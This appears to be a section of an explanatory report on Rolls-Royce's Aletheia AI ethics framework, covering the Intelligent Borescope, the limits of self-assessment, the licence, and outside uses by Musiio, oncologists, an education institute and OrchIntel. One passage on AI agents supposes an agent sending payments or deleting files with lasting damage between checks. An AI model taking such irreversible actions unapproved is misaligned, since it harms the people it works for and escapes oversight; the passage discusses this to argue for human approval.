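Rolls-Royce says it also applies the framework to the Intelligent Borescope. A borescope is a small camera that a technician inserts into an engine to inspect it without taking it apart. Rolls-Royce's *Harnessing the power of AI to deliver more Intelligent Engine inspections* describes a version in which a motorised tool turns the engine so that the camera can photograph each turbine blade. An AI application then maps the blade, much as facial recognition software maps a face, and looks for irregularities. Rolls-Royce trained the application on representative data from across its fleet.

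An operator has to review and approve the AI's predictions and can adjust them. Processing the data for some inspections now takes 10 minutes instead of 90. Rolls-Royce's *Intelligent borescope method*, a later account, still presents the AI as an aid to decisions about blades. It also mentions templates that standardise the images, which should make inspections easier to compare.

The operator's review clearly illustrates principle 13, which requires a team to state how authority is divided between people and AI. It is a weaker example of an independent check under principle 18, because the operator starts from the AI's prediction and may be inclined to agree with it. The check would be stronger if a second inspector assessed a sample of blades without seeing the predictions. The two articles give figures for time saved but none for missed or falsely reported damage, so they do not show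 how accurate the inspections are.

### The limits of self-assessment

The five checks narrow the search for the cause of a fault but cannot identify it. In the invented factory, a failed continuous test points to the software and a mismatched remainder points to the network, but a jump in rejections could come from either a broken lamp or a batch of bad parts. The records that principles 11 and 12 require can help if the cause lies in the algorithm or the training data.

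A harder problem is that a company assessing itself may not act in good faith, and the framework does not require it to publish its worksheet or show it to an outsider. Rolls-Royce says that organisations can use the evidence with approvers, stakeholders or auditors, but this helps only if those people can see the worksheet and check the documents and data it links to. An auditor who sees only the worksheet can judge whether the answers are complete but not whether they are true.

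Version 2.0 requires evidence, such as a test report, which makes superficial answers harder to give. *E-LENS* (2025), a paper on AI ethics assurance, criticises the European Union's self-assessment checklist for trustworthy AI because most of its questions need only a yes or no. Version 2.0 still sets no minimum level of accuracy or fairness, though, so a team can fill in a row with real evidence of a poor result.

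Even a conscientious team may start to treat completing the form as the goal. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), which sets out a training programme, warns that people may take a finished checklist as a guarantee of compliance. To counter this, it has participants debate the questions in groups. A team using the worksheet could similarly ask a colleague to argue against each important entry before sign-off.

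### Open-ended text and AI agents

The booklet has no guidance on applying the five checks to systems that write text or to AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. Judging by the wording of the principles, the data integrity check should work as well for these systems as for any other. The sense check and the continuous test would probably be much harder to apply. Free text has no obvious numerical range, and a question can have many good answers, so a team could not just compare the output with a stored one. People or another AI system would have to grade the answers, and they could make mistakes too.

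The comprehensiveness check would probably also be difficult with agents. The factory can expect 10,000 results from 10,000 parts, but an agent may decide how many steps a task requires. A team could still check whether the agent finished every task. Timing may matter more, because an agent that can send payments or delete files could do lasting damage between checks. A team would probably want a person to approve such actions beforehand, which none of the five checks requires.

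## Reuse and adoption outside Rolls-Royce

Any organisation may use the Aletheia Framework without paying Rolls-Royce or asking its permission. The evidence of outside use comes mainly from three cases between 2020 and 2022, which involve a music start-up, a group of cancer specialists and an education institute. There was also a software vendor's experiment in 2025.

### What the licence allows

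Rolls-Royce offers the framework under CC BY-ND 4.0, a standard Creative Commons licence. "BY" means users must give credit, and "ND" stands for "no derivatives". Rolls-Royce can stop distributing the framework, but it cannot withdraw the licence from people who keep to its terms. Anyone who breaks the terms loses their rights automatically, but regains them by correcting the breach within 30 days of discovering it.

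| Use | Allowed? | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Use the worksheet in a business, or charge clients for assessments made with it | Yes | No fee or royalty |
| Publish all or part of the framework, such as the five checks | Yes | Leave the text unaltered, credit Rolls-Royce, link to the licence and keep the copyright and warranty notices |
| Convert the worksheet to another format, such as a spreadsheet | Yes | Leave the content unaltered if sharing it |
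| Reword or translate the principles for private use | Yes | Do not share the result |
| Publish a reworded or translated version | No | Needs separate permission from Rolls-Royce |
| Suggest that Rolls-Royce endorses the user, or use its trademarks as a brand | No | Needs separate permission from Rolls-Royce |

Under the licence, sharing means making material available to the public, so a team can correct the faulty principle 29 on its own worksheet but cannot post the corrected version on its website. It can publish a separate note about the error. The licence does not mention completed forms, so a team that wants to publish its assessment should leave the principles unchanged and write only in the evidence column.

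The ban on sharing altered versions is compatible with the FAQ, where Rolls-Royce invites organisations to use the framework as inspiration for their own, with a credit. Copyright generally protects the wording of a text but not its ideas, so a hospital could write and publish its own checklist that moves from ethical statements to requirements and evidence. If it copied most of Rolls-Royce's principles and edited a few, it would probably need permission. The FAQ's invitation is too vague to rely on for this, so the hospital should ask for permission in writing.

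Users also carry most of the legal risk. Rolls-Royce offers no warranty and, as far as the law permits, excludes liability for any loss from using the framework. A company that left its system open to attack because it followed the text of principle 29 would probably struggle to recover its losses from Rolls-Royce.

### Musiio

Musiio, a Singapore start-up founded in 2018, trained an AI system to tag songs by features such as key and tempo. It tried the framework in 2021, and Rolls-Royce said it used lessons from the trial in version 2.0. Musiio's completed worksheet, which Rolls-Royce offers as an example, already has the text of version 2.0, so Musiio may have worked from a late draft, or someone may have moved its answers to the new form. Musiio wrote the answers itself, and the worksheet does not name an outside reviewer.

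Musiio filled in all 32 rows and was open about what it had not done. Under principle 28, it wrote that it could not afford an outside security review and worried about revealing its technology. Its co-founder Aron Pettersson would manage security while the company was less than five years old and had not reached a "series B", a later round of investment. Principle 28 does not require an outsider, so Musiio could have met it by showing that Pettersson had the necessary expertise. For the continuous test in principle 17, Musiio had some simple tests and was adding more detailed ones.

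Musiio's entry for principle 14 is one of the more useful ones. The company wrote that a person could tag one song with complete accuracy, but would be only 50% to 75% accurate over thousands of songs. It said its AI system was about 90% accurate and could tag two million songs in a day. A reviewer would still need to know how Musiio measured these figures, since people can disagree about a song's mood or genre.

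Several other entries do not answer the question:

- **Principle 11** requires an assessment of the algorithms for bias. Musiio wrote that it understood how its algorithms behaved, but kept the code and models confidential to the two founders. It gave no result of a bias assessment.
- **Principle 19** asks whether the system has made the right number of assessments. Musiio wrote that it had automated tests of the whole product, which does not show that every song received its tags.
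- **Principles 23 to 26** concern personal data. Musiio marked them "not relevant" because it held none, but under principle 22 it wrote that it complied with European data protection law for customer data elsewhere in its systems.
- **Principle 27** concerns export control, the laws that restrict sending sensitive goods and technology abroad. Musiio described how customers export data from its product.
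- **Principle 32** concerns the transfer of knowledge between AI systems. Musiio wrote about moving data within a data centre.

A careful reviewer would have returned these entries for more work. The answers to principles 27 and 32 also suggest that a single page explains too little for newcomers, at least where a principle uses specialist terms. Teams can use Musiio's worksheet to see how much a small company might write, but should not copy its answers. Under principle 29, for example, Musiio wrote only "As above, 28" because Rolls-Royce had given both principles the same text.

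Hazel Savage, Musiio's other co-founder, said in the press release for version 2.0 that the company was using the framework to guide its product strategy. Musiio later became part of the music platform SoundCloud. *Making music with AI?*, Water & Music's ethics guide for musicians, says that Musiio made "excellent use" of the framework but does not describe any change to a product. The guide also names the framework as an inspiration for its practical approach, though it takes most of its method from the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics.

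### Cancer care

Matthew Katz, a cancer doctor in Massachusetts, contacted Rolls-Royce soon after the first edition came out. He had heard about the framework on BBC radio, according to Rolls-Royce's *Helping guide AI ethics in oncology and beyond*, while Manchester Cancer Research Centre's *The ALETHEIA framework in radiation oncology* traces the contact to an exchange on Twitter. Katz worked on an adaptation with Marianne Aznar, a radiotherapy physicist at the University of Manchester, and four specialists from British and American hospitals.

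Katz was concerned about bias in the data. Health data come mostly from clinical trials and research, often at elite institutions, so they may leave out many of the patients a doctor sees. Aznar said radiotherapy research had concentrated on AI's accuracy, and she hoped the framework would start discussions about the other conditions for using AI in clinics.

The group rewrote several principles for radiotherapy. In the Rolls-Royce worksheet for cancer care, principle 4 covers changes to jobs and also AI's effect on communication between patients and professionals. Principle 5 suggests specific training, such as anatomy lessons for staff who outline tumours and organs on scans. Principle 6 replaces the supply chain with the hospital department, referring doctors, patients and community care. This suits a hospital better, because the general version covers patients under principle 6 only if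 the team counts them as customers.

Principles 4 and 5 in the adaptation no longer mention consulting employees or their representatives. The omission is surprising because Manchester Cancer Research Centre reports that health service staff need assurance that they will not lose their jobs to AI, and praises the framework for considering the workforce. A hospital that uses the adaptation should restore the consultation. It may do so on its own copy, but it would need permission under the licence to publish the result.

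Katz, Aznar and Matthew Williams, another member of the group, also wrote a three-page article with two Rolls-Royce employees, Hallows and Glazier. *Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence in Radiotherapy*, published in *Clinical Oncology* in 2022, argues that ethics frameworks can help oncologists get the most benefit from AI for the least harm, and that engineering and oncology can learn from each other. The abstract reports no trial of the framework in a clinic.

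Rolls-Royce suggests that hospitals apply the monitoring and quality assurance used for aircraft engines to the software that plans radiotherapy and manages a department's work. It also expects staff to need new training as AI takes over some of their tasks. Once a system is 99.9% accurate, the company writes, monitoring the remaining "0.01%" will be an important part of their jobs. The remainder is actually 0.1%, so staff would have to find ten errors in every 10,000 decisions instead of one.

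Those errors may be hard to find. Aznar warned of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer once it seems to perform well. When she spoke to the Manchester centre, staff had to review all of an AI system's work, and the review still took almost as long as doing the work from scratch.

Neither Rolls-Royce nor the Manchester centre names an AI system that a hospital has assessed with the adaptation. The collaboration therefore produced a proposal for radiotherapy, backed by respected specialists, but no evidence of how well it works. Rolls-Royce also says it is using the framework to develop healthcare AI that might one day detect post-partum depression from people's faces, but it names no product or clinical partner.

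### Education

The Institute for Ethical AI in Education, a British body founded in 2018, wrote a guide for schools and other organisations that buy AI products. The guide drew on expert interviews, eight roundtables and an online summit of more than 200 people. The University of Buckingham's *The Institute for Ethical AI in Education* dates an update to 25 March 2021, nine months before version 2.0 of the Aletheia Framework, so the institute could have drawn only on the framework's first edition or an earlier draft.

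Lord Clement-Jones, who chaired The Institute for Ethical AI in Education, said it had "adapted" the Aletheia Framework for its needs. The formal credit in the institute's *The Ethical Framework for AI in Education* is more modest. The main text does not mention Rolls-Royce. According to the OECD catalogue entry *Aletheia Framework*, which Rolls-Royce wrote, the annex credits the Aletheia Framework with having "informed and influenced" the document's structure.

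A comparison supports the modest description:

| Feature | Aletheia Framework | Education framework |
|---|---|---|
| Main users | Organisations that develop or deploy AI | Schools and others that buy and use AI |
| Size | 16 contexts and 32 principles | 9 objectives and 33 criteria |
| General aim | An ethic, such as freedom from bias | An objective, such as equity between groups of learners |
| Task | A realisation principle | A criterion |
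| Response | Evidence, or a reason why the principle does not apply | An answer to a checklist question |
| Monitoring | Five checks on outputs and data flow | Reviews of whether the AI product achieves its purpose |

Both documents turn a general aim into numbered tasks, but the education framework has its own wording and subject matter. It requires schools to teach students about AI and to provide places where no system is assessing them. The institute also labels each question with a stage, such as "pre-procurement" or "implementation". Rolls-Royce puts the stages in a separate lifecycle map, which is less convenient for someone filling in the worksheet.

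The biggest difference is that the school judges the supplier's evidence. Thirteen of the 33 criteria depend on information or action from the supplier, which the school must insist on. A school can refuse to buy a product if the answers are poor, so suppliers have a commercial reason to provide good ones. This partly addresses the weakness of self-assessment, but only if the school can tell a good answer from a poor one. The framework often leaves that judgment to the question "are you satisfied?"

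The institute closed after finishing its work. When the education framework came out, Nord Anglia Education, which ran 73 schools at the time and had helped fund the institute, said it would put the framework at the centre of its decisions about buying technology. That promise concerns the institute's criteria rather than Rolls-Royce's, and it does not show that any school has used the Aletheia Framework.

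### Catalogue listings

In its OECD entry, Rolls-Royce says that several sectors have used the framework, and gives the same three examples of education, oncology and a music start-up. The company also says that AI developers found the framework had "aided their innovation", but does not name them. Users can submit their own experiences to the OECD catalogue, which showed none for the framework in mid-2026.

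An online resource hub for the British public sector has two entries on the Aletheia Framework. Thomas (2024), in *Rolls Royce Aletheia Governance Framework*, describes it as a 32-step process that any organisation can follow. James (2024), in an entry with the same title, recommends consulting it when designing AI projects and notes that Rolls-Royce has business interests in AI. Neither entry names a public body that has used the framework.

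### OrchIntel's automation experiment

In October 2025, the software company OrchIntel published an experiment with IOA Core, its program for controlling the decisions of AI systems. The program has several language models vote on each decision and blocks any decision that breaks a set limit. OrchIntel's *Operationalizing Aletheia v2.0 at Runtime* (2025) claims that IOA Core automated 65% of the framework and reduced bias by 37%.

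OrchIntel is inconsistent about what it automated. Its web summary, *Operationalizing Aletheia v2.0 at Runtime with IOA Core* (2025), refers to 74 "ethical assessment facets", while the paper lists 12 facets and elsewhere refers to 32 checks, 21 of them automated. The framework has 32 principles, but the paper does not list the 32 checks. The 12 facets include explaining an AI system's reasoning and letting people challenge its decisions, which no principle requires. They leave out export control and the loss of skills, which the framework covers.

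OrchIntel's rating of "stakeholder engagement" also casts doubt on the 65%. The company first counts it as fully automated because the program keeps a record of decisions, but later rates it as only 60% automated because a program cannot consult people while making a decision. A record of a machine's decisions cannot replace the discussions with employees in principles 4, 5 and 8.

The bias result comes from a medical scenario with synthetic data, in which a panel of models scored 0.115 and GPT-4 alone scored 0.182. The paper does not explain how it calculated the score. The accuracy figures also conflict. OrchIntel reports 99.2% agreement with human assessors, a false positive rate of 5.1% and a false negative rate of 2.8%. If all three figures compare the program with the same assessors, it must have disagreed with them on at least 2.8% of decisions, so agreement could not have exceeded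 97.2%.

OrchIntel gives no source for its estimate that a manual assessment costs $50,000 to $200,000, so the figure is unreliable for budgeting. It also wrongly describes ethics frameworks such as Aletheia as tools for use after deployment. The company calls its own program experimental and rules out production and commercial use. The paper shows that a vendor was still interested in the framework in 2025, but not that an organisation was using it to assess a working product.

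### Independent evaluation and recent use

There is no known independent evaluation of the framework, though one may exist. Researchers could usefully test it by giving several teams the same AI system and comparing their worksheets, or by introducing faults and seeing whether the five checks catch them. The people who described the three early cases had all worked with the framework or with Rolls-Royce, so their accounts are good evidence of what they did but not an independent assessment of how well the framework worked.

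The framework also seems to have had little influence on research in the field where it had specialist support. In *Black box no more*, Stogiannos, Malik and colleagues (2023) reviewed work on governing AI in medical imaging and radiotherapy in Britain. They searched three databases in 2022 for sources including government guidance and white papers, and selected 35 of the 4,225 they found. The review discusses the European Union's ethics guidelines and a health service guide to buying AI, but cites neither the Aletheia Framework nor the article by Hallows and colleagues, which had appeared that February. This is only weak evidence about use in clinics, because a search can miss a relevant article and hospitals may use a framework that researchers do not cite.

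OrchIntel's experiment is the only known new outside work with the framework from 2025 and 2026. There is no later worksheet from Musiio and no report of a hospital using the cancer-care version. Use could be wider, because organisations do not have to publish their worksheets or tell Rolls-Royce that they use the framework. An organisation that wants evidence of current use before adopting the framework could ask Rolls-Royce to put it in touch with recent users.
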